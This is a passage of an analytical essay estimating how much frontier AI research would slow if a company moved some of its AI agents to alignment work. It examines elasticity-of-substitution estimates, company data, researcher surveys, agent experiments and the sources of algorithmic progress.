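Davidson replied that some evidence supports the assumption. Companies pay very high salaries for good researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so more of either would still seem to help. In Bob's world nobody would pay for extra chips, since Bob couldn't use the ones he had. Davidson's answer seems right for a company staffed mostly by people, but it is weaker for one that runs tens of thousands of agents, because researchers' salaries don't show the value of one more agent.

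The answer depends heavily on α. The next table shows the same example for other values of α, where labour falls from 100 units to 50, E is fixed at 1 and there is no penalty for parallel work.

| σ | Loss if α = 0.2 (labour mattered more at the start) | Loss if α = 0.5 | Loss if α = 0.8 (compute mattered more at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.71 | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.83 | 35% | 19% | 6% |
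| 1 | 43% | 29% | 13% |
| 2.58 | 49% | 48% | 41% |

At σ = 0.71, the loss from diversion ranges from 3% to 25% of research effort, or from about 4 to 38 days a year, so knowing σ exactly would not be enough to determine the loss. At the same σ, the ceiling also falls from 56 when α is 0.2 to 1.7 when α is 0.8.

The result depends even more on when the company was balanced than on the exact proportions of that balance. In the example, the company was balanced before it had agents and then added 99 units of labour without adding any experiment compute. Suppose instead that it bought chips as fast as it added agents and is balanced now. Halving its labour then reduces research effort by 33% at σ = 0.5, 31% at 0.71, 29% at 1 and 27% at 2.58. The loss is large at every σ and slightly larger when the inputs are complements. A low σ makes the loss small only for a company whose labour has outgrown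 its experiment compute.

The present mix is therefore more useful to know than the starting one, and Cunningham and colleagues show how it could be inferred from a company's budget. If a company chooses its inputs to get the most research for its money, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the company has 1% more of that input. A company that spends a third of its research budget on people and agents would lose roughly 3.5% of its research effort by giving up a tenth of that labour, and σ hardly changes this figure for such a small move.

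Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing models, but agents did little research then, and the present split is unknown. Companies may also divide their budgets badly, in which case the shares only reflect what managers believe each input is worth. Even so, a manager's belief about what the next thousand agents are worth is probably better evidence than a value of α picked for convenience.

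### Delays that level off or keep growing

The CES formula describes research at one moment. It gives no account of how this year's discoveries affect next year's research, and some people would rather start from a model that does. The economist Charles Jones developed the usual one for research in general, and a forum post on compute limits proposes a version of it for AI:

Growth of A per year = θ × A^φ × E^κ × N^λ

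Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and κ and λ measure how strongly discovery responds to compute and labour. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the one before.

Because this equation multiplies compute by labour, it has σ = 1 built in. It has no ceiling, and halving the labour always slows discovery by the same percentage. A company that switches from CES to this equation is therefore assuming how much diversion would immediately slow discovery, which is what it wanted to find out. It can combine the two equations by calculating R with the CES formula and using R^λ in place of the separate terms for compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu do this, and so does METR, with σ fixed at 1.

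Adding the Jones part changes how the delay builds up. In the example at σ = 1, the company loses 29% of its research effort. Suppose that it never moves the agents back, and that its research effort would otherwise have grown just fast enough for algorithms to keep improving 3x a year. Let λ be 1 and φ be 0, which fits Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort.

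If better algorithms do nothing except make the next idea harder to find, the company is 29 days behind after one year instead of 43. It has made fewer discoveries, so it still has easier ones left to find. The gap keeps widening but never passes 47 days.

Better algorithms also let a company run more agents on the same chips. A company that has fallen behind can therefore run fewer agents than it otherwise would, in addition to losing the ones it moved to alignment. Better algorithms may also let a company run more experiments on the same chips, if the experiments don't have to grow along with the frontier. Each of these effects lengthens the delay.

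| What better algorithms do | Days behind after 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make further ideas harder to find | 29 | 41 | 47 |
| Also allow more agents on the same chips | 36 | 59 | 93 |
| Also allow more experiments on the same chips | 43 | 87 | no limit |

The bottom row matches the simple conversion of 43 days a year because the benefits of better algorithms exactly cancel the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the benefits were any stronger, AI progress would accelerate even without growth in chips or staff, and the company would fall behind by more each year than the year before.

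Cunningham and colleagues roughly check whether AI research has reached that point. They calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for this to be true. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which implies that the delay from a permanent diversion would level off after a few years. But they also find that the gain has been rising lately, so a company that diverts agents in 2027 may not be able to count on the delay leveling off.

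## Estimates of how far labour can replace compute

Nobody seems to have measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, for AI research in an experiment. Estimates run from about zero to 2.58, which leaves almost completely open how much would be lost by moving agents to alignment. The value that started the argument, 0.7, was estimated for American factories.

### A value borrowed from factories

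Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used data on individual plants to estimate how easily American manufacturers replace workers with capital (machines and buildings). When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, each plant automates a little, and plants that already rely on machines take business from plants that rely on workers. The σ for the whole sector combines both effects. They put it at about 0.7 and found it stable since 1970. The journal version (2021) gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and reported a slight decline. The difference matters for AI because the most that extra labour can add is lower at a σ of 0.5 than at 0.7.

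Epoch AI used the older figure to argue against a software-driven intelligence explosion, in a passage Davidson quotes in his Forethought note. It acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research, but pointed out that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. It argued that a σ of 0.7 would make an explosion die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold limit came from.

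He distrusted the factory figure for several reasons. In studies of this kind, the ratio of labour to capital often changes by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Most of the studies also cover short periods. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and agents that think fast might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. Factory data also don't cover workers who become smarter or quicker. Finally, AI researchers can test an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

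All of this suggests a higher σ for AI research, but some of it matters less for diversion than for an explosion. Diversion changes how many agents work on capabilities, not how clever they are. Moving half the agents changes the ratio of labour to compute by at most a factor of two, which is about as much as the factory studies cover. The starting point is a bigger problem for applying those studies, because no factory has had anything like 30,000 identical workers who never tire.

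### Estimates from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. They assumed that a company buys the mix of staff and research compute that gets a given amount of research done most cheaply. If so, its purchases reveal σ through this equation:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is pay and r is the price of compute. σ is the slope of the line that relates the logarithm of compute per employee (K/H) to the logarithm of pay relative to the price of compute (w/r). Each company has its own constant, so a company that always used a lot of compute doesn't distort the estimate of σ.

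The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and all end in 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 company-years, although the years they list add up to 25. They assumed that AI did none of the research labour in this period.

Much of the data is guesswork. The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include operations and product staff. The best pay figures come from the accounts of DeepMind and, for three years, OpenAI. The rest come from job adverts, news reports and salary websites. Compute prices are based on cloud rental rates and guesses about which chips each company was using. Training compute is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for each company's notable models, and if a company released no major model in a year, the previous year's figure is reused.

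Data on research compute was the hardest to find. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

They estimated two models. The first uses research compute directly. The second assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments, which become more expensive as the largest models grow. It counts these experiments as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. That adds a term to the equation:

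ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln T

T is training compute. The table gives σ from the main estimates and from the authors' checks.

| Data used | Company-years | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
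| Prices predicted from local wages | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

σ can't be negative in this model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. After allowing for errors in the data, the standard errors are 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second. σ could then be roughly 1.3 to 3.9 in the first model and anything up to roughly 0.7 in the second, so even the second result doesn't quite rule out the factory figure.

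The table's estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which contradicts Whitfill and Wu's statement that every check gave qualitatively similar results, with labour and raw compute always substitutes. But its margin of error includes 1, so it would be fairer to say that one change to the compute prices made a strong result inconclusive.

### Why the two models disagree

The same purchases can lead to opposite conclusions under the two models. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to pay, and a company responds by buying four times as much research compute per employee. Under the first model, σ is 2, because compute per employee doubled twice while its relative price halved once.

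If frontier training runs grew tenfold over the same period, a near-frontier experiment would need ten times the compute at half the price, so it would cost five times as much relative to pay. With four times the compute, the company could run only 0.4 times as many of these experiments per employee. The quantity would fall by a factor of 2.5 as the price rose fivefold, which makes σ about 0.57.

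In both versions, the company now spends twice as much on compute for every dollar of pay. If compute got cheaper, the company must have been replacing labour with it, but if experiments got more expensive, the company must have found them hard to do without. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need raw compute or experiments that keep pace with the frontier, and we can't settle it from the company's purchases alone.

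### What the fixed ratio does to the results

In the second model, setting research compute at a third of training compute implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, so DeepMind in 2014 could run as many as OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this in a footnote and warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

The algebra shows how much depends on it. With K equal to T/3, the left side of the second equation becomes ln T − ln 3 − ln H. Training compute is now on both sides. Moving it all to the right leaves:

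ln H = constant − σ × ln(w/r) + σ × ln T

Research compute no longer appears in the equation, which now describes only hiring. The reported σ of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, headcount rose by about 0.1% for every 1% that pay rose relative to the price of compute. That may be true, but it doesn't measure how companies traded off researchers against experiments, because the data don't record experiments separately.

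The rearranged equation contains σ twice, so σ can be estimated in two ways. Whitfill and Wu report only the estimate based on prices. The other uses the growth of headcount relative to training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite headcount growth of 2x to 3x a year at Anthropic and OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, while training compute generally grew 4x to 5x a year. If σ were close to zero, headcount should not have grown with training compute. With constant prices, those rates imply a σ between 0.43 and 0.79. Compute became cheaper relative to pay, which raises the estimate. If pay rose by a third each year relative to the price of compute, the top of the range would reach 1.

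This rough check combines two companies' hiring with an industry-wide trend and still assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so it can't replace the regression. But it suggests that the same model and much the same data are compatible with a σ well above zero.

Errors in the training figures could explain the gap. Headcount, training compute and relative pay all rose over the decade. If the training figures are too noisy to account for all the growth in staff, the regression will attribute some of it to rising relative pay. The resulting positive link between pay and headcount lowers the estimate of σ, possibly below zero. The second model explains 98% of the variation, but this is weak evidence for its estimate, because the fit comes partly from using training compute to predict itself.

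The first model measures research compute per employee as training compute per employee divided by three. A company that trained a bigger model because investors gave it more money would therefore look as if it were replacing staff with compute. This probably makes the estimate of 2.58 too high.

Whether the ratio stayed constant matters more than whether one third is correct. Epoch AI later estimated that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which means everything else took about nine times as much compute as final runs. That is 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu used. If the true ratio had been 9 everywhere throughout the decade, both estimates of σ would be unchanged, because a constant error only shifts the constant in the equation. If the ratio rose or fell as compute got cheaper, both estimates would be wrong.

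### Replies from readers and authors

Whitfill and Wu first posted their results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers raised several of these problems. One pointed out that the training figures were far too low. Whitfill and Wu's method implies that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, but the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. They replied with the argument about constant errors, but accepted that the gap should make people less confident in the estimates.

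Another reader thought the assumption that companies minimise costs was wrong. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. If so, Anthropic should spend more on researchers than on chips. It does the opposite, and the reader calculated that its ratio of researcher spending to chip spending was too low by a factor of about nine. The authors replied that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which reduces the factor to about 3.5, still a large mismatch. They agreed that the difficulty of hiring quickly, or bulk discounts on chips, could bias σ. If the reader's guess is right, a shortage of compute limits Anthropic's research less than a shortage of human researchers does.

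A third objection was that better algorithms let a company run more experiments of a given size on the same chips. The paper accepted that, if true, this would make its first estimate wrong, because the estimate understates how fast useful compute got cheaper. Counting the gain adds the same amount of growth to both compute per employee and the price ratio, which pulls σ towards 1. For example, if pay rose 40% a year relative to chip prices and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an estimate of 2.58 would fall to about 1.4. The second model isn't affected, because better algorithms improve the efficiency of final training runs and experiments equally.

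Readers also noted that the paper treats all labour as the same. More researchers might help little without more compute, but faster or more capable researchers could still get more out of each experiment. The authors agreed that this was a limitation.

Whitfill and Wu said on the forum that they would choose the near-frontier model if they had to, because adding training compute to the first regression should not have changed the price coefficient if the first model were correct. That test is weak here, because training compute is also part of what the regression is meant to explain. In the paper, they make the same argument more cautiously and don't choose between the models. They add that four companies are a small sample, that growth in training compute explains a lot of the variation, and that pay and compute use might both respond to a third cause. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues,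 including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

### What researchers guess

In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers discussed a scenario with abundant AI labour. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, though they stressed how unsure they were. They expected agents to get considerably more out of limited compute, but thought the time experiments take would still limit the pace of progress.

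If "abundant" means unlimited, their range can be converted into σ. With equal starting weights, a maximum speed-up of 2 implies a σ of 0.5, and a maximum of 20 implies 0.81. Varying the starting weight α between 0.2 and 0.8 widens the range to 0.3–0.93. If the researchers had a large but limited workforce in mind, σ would be higher. The researchers were guessing at speed-ups and never saw this formula, but the resulting values of σ are close to the factory figures.

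They also partly conflict with Davidson's own view. He wrote in his Forethought note that he found a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, but much of the range from the interviews lies below 10.

He also cites a survey by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would go if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee, rather than its median one. The median answer was six times faster, so the researchers thought quality matters a great deal even with the same chips. The answers don't show how much the company would lose if it had fewer researchers of the same quality.

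A forum commenter used survey answers collected for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, to estimate that the pace of research varies with compute to the power 0.43 and with the number of researchers working in parallel to the power 0.32. Cutting compute to a fifth would then halve the pace of progress, and halving the number of researchers would cut it by about 20%. That 20% loss would be hard to call small, even though it is less than half the share of labour removed. Fixed powers like these assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so they can't be used to test whether σ is 1.

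CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about their use of compute. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding, and as a limit on which projects they took on. Academic and industry researchers gave similar answers. The survey is a reason not to assume that compute has always been the limit, but it is poor evidence about a company with tens of thousands of AI agents. It predates such agents, and few of the people surveyed could have been running frontier experiments.

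Recent surveys of AI's usefulness don't settle the question either. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more value they create with AI. It separated this from how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, because people also use AI for tasks they otherwise wouldn't have bothered to do, such as building an interactive dashboard. Cunningham and colleagues give the reported gains in value as 1.4x to 2x. But an engineer who produces twice as much valuable code may still have to wait for chips to test it, so the company's research may speed up by much less.

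Forecasts come closer to estimating the combined effect. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, how likely it was that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR then asked both groups to suppose that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the experts thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. They might have believed that compute would hold research back, but they might equally have expected companies to be slow to use such AI, or the panel to be wrong.

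### Experiments that could settle it

An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Because the amounts are random, the result wouldn't depend on whether the company had divided its budget sensibly. They note that this would be expensive, and that varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. Varying AI labour is also more relevant to diversion, because the company would be moving agents.

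Other researchers have proposed two experiments. One would randomly assign compute budgets to see how much each researcher can discover with less. The other would test how often improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones, which would show whether near-frontier experiments are needed. Only a few companies could do the full version of this second test, because it eventually requires paying for a large run.

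The cheapest option Cunningham and colleagues offer is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with:

- (A) twice the researchers and the same compute
- (B) twice the compute and the same researchers
- (C) twice as much of both

Under the CES formula, the three answers imply a value of σ. If A times B equals C, σ is 1. If the product is smaller than C, labour and compute are complements, and if it is larger, they are substitutes. For example, suppose a manager answers that progress would be 1.3 (A), 1.5 (B) and 2 (C) times its present rate. A times B is then 1.95, which is less than 2, and σ is about 0.82.

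The result is very sensitive to small errors in the manager's answer. If the manager had said 1.35 instead of 1.3, σ would be about 1.12, and labour and compute would count as substitutes. Few managers can judge their team's prospects to within five percentage points. Asking about larger changes would help, as the next table shows for a company where labour and compute start with equal weight.

| σ | Progress with twice the labour | Progress with ten times the labour |
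|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.8x |
| 0.71 | 1.38x | 2.4x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 3.2x |
| 2.58 | 1.47x | 4.6x |

Managers would find it harder to imagine ten times the labour than twice as much, but their answers wouldn't need to be nearly as precise.

A company that only wants to know how much diverting agents would slow its research could ask directly how much less progress it would make with half as many agents and the same compute. The answer would estimate the loss without requiring σ, α or any assumption about when the company was balanced. It would be better still to take half the agents away from a few randomly chosen teams for a month and measure how their progress changes. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside frontier companies among the work to be done.

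## Whether agents can reduce the need for experiments

The main objection to premise 1, that compute rather than labour limits capabilities research, is that agents might find ways to need fewer experiments. Tom Davidson raises it in his Forethought note, which lists what a company could do with abundant labour besides wait for chips. Only some of these savings depend on how many agents work on capabilities, and moving agents to alignment would reduce only those.

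### Choosing experiments and stopping them early

The simplest way to save compute is to skip tests that will fail. In the earlier example of a company with twenty ideas, all the small tests together used 400,000 of the 6 million chip-hours, and one large test used 5 million. If agents could discard half the ideas before any testing, the company would save only 200,000 chip-hours, or about 3%. If they persuaded it to skip a large test that was going to fail, it would save 5 million, or 83%.

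Good judgement therefore matters most when the company decides what to test at scale. Sholto Douglas, a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, calls this "shot calling". Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiment compute limits AI companies, but acknowledges that this limit would not apply if agents could predict the results of experiments. It says agents are unlikely to do this much better than people, because some very clever researchers with decades of experience already make these decisions.

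Agents can also compare a run in progress with an earlier one at the same point and stop the new run if it is clearly behind. Suppose that four of the five ideas in medium tests fail, and agents stop each failing run a third of the way through. That would save 320,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the total. But agents may also stop runs that would have succeeded, since some changes make a model learn more slowly at first and do better later.

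In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) expects researchers who are short of compute to run smaller tests and stop them sooner. He points out that the leading companies had plenty of compute in the past, so they may be able to save more of it than their past practice suggests. But stopping runs early doesn't take many agents, because adding more doesn't help once each run has an agent watching it.

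### Extrapolating from small runs

A company could save far more compute by skipping the large test. Researchers train a model at several small sizes, plot its error against the compute used, and extend the line to the size they care about. If the new method's line stays below the old method's, they can adopt the new method without a large run. More labour helps because each small run needs careful tuning to make the comparison fair.

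The best-known failure of this approach was a wrong answer about how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from small runs that most of the extra compute should go into a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the corrected split is 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023 models, though they don't know how many developers had used the old one.

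Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to three causes: small models, a parameter count that left some out, and a warm-up period that was the same length for every run. Only the first comes from a shortage of compute. More careful work might have caught the other two without larger runs, which gives some support to Davidson's view that labour can replace experiments.

### Making code faster

Agents can also make the same chips do more. Much of the work on speed is on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. A faster kernel gives the same answers as the old one, so an agent can test it by checking its answers and timing it, without training a model. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that completes a test about every 90 seconds, or 300 to 400 in a ten-hour run.

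Google's AlphaEvolve is the clearest case from a frontier company of an AI agent saving compute. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made one important kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

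The first two figures imply that the kernel took up only 4% to 5% of Gemini's training time. Even an infinitely fast version couldn't have saved more than that, so agents need to find many such improvements to change the pace of research. Still, at Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute, a 1% saving would be worth about $100 million a quarter.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's agents write kernels about as good as those of human experts, in hours instead of weeks. This mainly saves labour rather than compute, because the experts' kernels would have run about as fast.

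The gains are also smaller when the code is already well optimized. In *KernelShift* (2026), the best agents made code from one general-purpose library run 2.74 times as fast, but the best agent's version of a chip vendor's highly tuned code ran at only 0.70 times the original speed. Although these tests used ordinary processors rather than AI chips, a frontier company's training code is probably closer to the vendor's code.

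### Improving models without large test runs

The CES formula assumes that research needs both labour and compute, so a shortage of either holds back progress. Davidson thinks it is more accurate to picture several separate routes to more capable AI, where a company needs only one to work. For example, the company can build better software around an existing model, or have the model generate training data for its successor. Some routes may need hardly any large experiments, and the company can assign its agents to those.

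Improving the training data may be one such route. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured progress in AI software could come from better data rather than better algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale test of this, which compares the gains from five years of model design improvements with those from replacing a 2019 collection of web pages with a 2025 one. The newer collection was much larger, and its makers had trained a model to pick out useful text. Most of the gains came from the data, though the article calls it naive to conclude that model design hardly mattered.

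Thousands of agents could share the work of cleaning and sorting text. But researchers still have to train a model on that text to learn whether the work helped, and a gain on a small collection may not hold for a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues note that frontier models need ever more text, which may force developers to accept lower-quality text.

Even if premise 1 is true of the next big training run, these routes weaken the case that little is lost by moving agents to alignment. An agent that adds nothing to that run may still be able to improve data or agent software, and moving it to alignment gives up that work. The loss shrinks as more agents work on the same routes and use up the easy improvements.

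### What agents did with $10,000

In a study published in July, METR (2026) measured how well agents improve small-model training when they pay for their own experiments. The study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

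METR used interviews and an AI judge to estimate that people now need about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It then gave agents running on six models up to $10,000 each and access to 32 chips. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people would have made the same progress as the agent. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

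The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were good enough to accept. The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what a speed-up costs people. If a 1% speed-up costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon is $14,400.

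Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and the agents spent thousands of dollars on them to match one or two human contributions. By contrast, one contestant METR interviewed spent about $3,000 on chips for 18 records, or less than $170 per record. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting settings. So these agents used compute to make up for weak judgement, while the objection to premise 1 depends on agents using good judgement to save compute.

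METR blames this partly on its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to far more chips than most contestants used. Agents that had to queue for chips might choose their tests more carefully. The contestants did well with few chips, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

The study also suggests why copies of an agent may duplicate each other's work. METR thinks agents can find only certain types of improvement, so extra copies might add little even if chips were free. That supports premise 2 but not premise 1.

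### Do ideas need testing near the frontier?

A full test in the NanoGPT contest takes less than two minutes, so contestants, unlike frontier companies, never have to guess whether a small gain will survive in a larger model. Inference Magazine argues that frontier companies have to try every improvement at several increasing model sizes, and it quotes Douglas's warning that changes which help a small model can hurt a large one. Each additional researcher also takes experiment compute from the others, so research could go faster without a newcomer whose ideas are worse than those of the best researchers.

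Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme about five times faster, which implies that its pace is proportional to compute to the power of 0.7. If σ is 1 and doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace, the exponent on labour is 0.3. Halving the labour would then slow research by 19%, which is less than the 29% in the earlier example but still substantial.

Davidson has two replies. The first is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from tests that use an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute. The second is that over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. He argues that it would have if research depended on those experiments.

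The second reply assumes that measured progress reflects a steady flow of new discoveries, which Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Its main model assumed that better methods help small and large models by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing well-known improvements from small models, one at a time and together. In total, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

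They then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. They trained both at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending these trends to 2023 levels of compute and adding estimates for other changes gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and the corrected recipe for dividing compute between model size and training text.

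A discovery whose benefit grows with scale keeps producing measured progress for years afterwards. The transformer was introduced in 2017, and its advantage over the LSTM has grown with every larger training run since. Progress measured against the LSTM could therefore have continued even if near-frontier experiments had become too scarce for researchers to discover much else. Davidson's second reply fails unless he can show that researchers also kept making new discoveries at the same rate.

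His first reply is stronger, because Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's growing advantage in models thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations on a single machine with eight chips, about 1/300 of the training compute that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

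Barnett looked at 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Nine needed almost no arithmetic, though some of those needed many chips for a short time. Among the rest, compute per innovation grew about 2.5x a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1x a year in the training compute of notable models, so compute per innovation shrank by nearly 40% a year relative to the compute used to train those models.

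These figures understate how much compute innovation takes. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. He left out failed attempts and often the larger tests that later showed the idea still worked at scale. Researchers also didn't know in advance which small result would matter. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the best changes may look modest in small models, and that some might even look harmful. Their 3,360-fold figure extrapolates from small runs and leaves out better data and reinforcement learning, so it may be wrong too.

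The evidence fits the view that researchers can find many ideas with little compute but need some large tests to decide which ones to trust. If so, agents can do a lot of useful work before they run short of compute, but they can't remove the need for the large tests.

If gains depend on scale, moving agents to alignment may also delay a company less than the earlier calculation suggested. That calculation was based on all algorithmic progress needing current research, so losing 10% of research effort put a company 15 days behind after a year. If 88% of that progress came automatically from bigger training runs, the delay would be less than two days. This is an extreme case, because the 88% describes past gains and someone first had to invent the transformer. Averaging over time may also be misleading, because that one invention accounts for 72% of the gains Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.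 Moving agents away could cause almost no delay for years and then hold up the next discovery of that size.

### When research reorganises around agents

Davidson's point that σ rises as companies reorganise comes from a hypothesis by Charles Jones. A company that suddenly gets more workers still uses methods designed for the old number, so the new workers have to wait for machines. Over time it invents methods that use more labour and fewer machines. A bakery with too many bakers and one oven might switch to elaborate cakes, which take hours to decorate but little time to bake. On this hypothesis, σ is low in the short run and approaches 1 in the long run.

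Something similar may have happened at the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had trouble getting advanced chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips for a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which also excludes the experiments that led to the design. But the comparison suggests that researchers can find ways around a shortage of chips.

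If agents can reorganise AI research in days or weeks, as Davidson suggests, the period in which a company can move them to alignment with little loss of research effort may be short. If σ rose from 0.5 to 1, the company in the earlier example, with 100 units of labour, would lose 29% of its research effort, rather than 1%, by moving half of that labour. The company would lose least by moving agents soon after they arrive, before it has learned how to use them all.

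The change could take much longer than weeks, however. To replace large tests with small ones, a company has to learn which small tests it can trust, and that requires some large runs for comparison. Agents can't finish a three-month training run sooner by thinking faster. Davidson himself doesn't rule out a hard compute limit. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, within a year and without more hardware, AI software will improve by the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

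### More agents or better agents

Many arguments against a compute bottleneck are about agents that are smarter or faster than today's researchers. Moving some agents to alignment only reduces how many are left to do other AI research, so such an argument can be a good reason to expect rapid AI progress without showing that the move would slow it much.

In METR's contest, spending more on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 produced no real improvement, while the newer models kept finding improvements as their budgets grew into the thousands of dollars. A company that wanted to win would gain more from switching to a better model than from running more copies of an old one.

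| Why compute may limit research less | Does it make moving copies to alignment more expensive? |
|---|---|
| Agents become smarter | Not directly, because the remaining agents are just as smart |
| Agents think faster | Not directly, because the remaining agents are just as fast |
| Agents choose better experiments | Only if it takes many copies to choose well |
| Agents stop failing runs early | Only until every run has an agent watching it |
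| Small runs can replace large ones | Yes, because the company can run more tests, and each needs labour |
| Agents make code faster | Yes, while there are savings left to find |
| Some research needs no large tests | Yes, until agents crowd those areas too |
| Research reorganises around abundant labour | Yes, because σ rises |

Better agents can still indirectly change how much research effort a company loses by moving agents to alignment. With σ now at 0.71, the company with 100 units of labour loses 10% of its research effort by moving half its agents. If a new model lets each agent do ten times as much work, the company has even more labour for each experiment, and the loss falls to 5%. But if the new model instead makes each experiment ten times as informative, the company has in effect ten times the experiment compute, and the loss rises to 20%.

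Faster agents don't complete proportionally more tests, because they still have to wait for each test to run. In *AutoKernel*, the agent's thinking and editing take 30 of the 90 seconds in each cycle, so an agent that did both instantly would complete only 50% more tests in the same time. When tests take longer, thinking and editing take up a smaller share of the cycle, and a faster agent helps even less.

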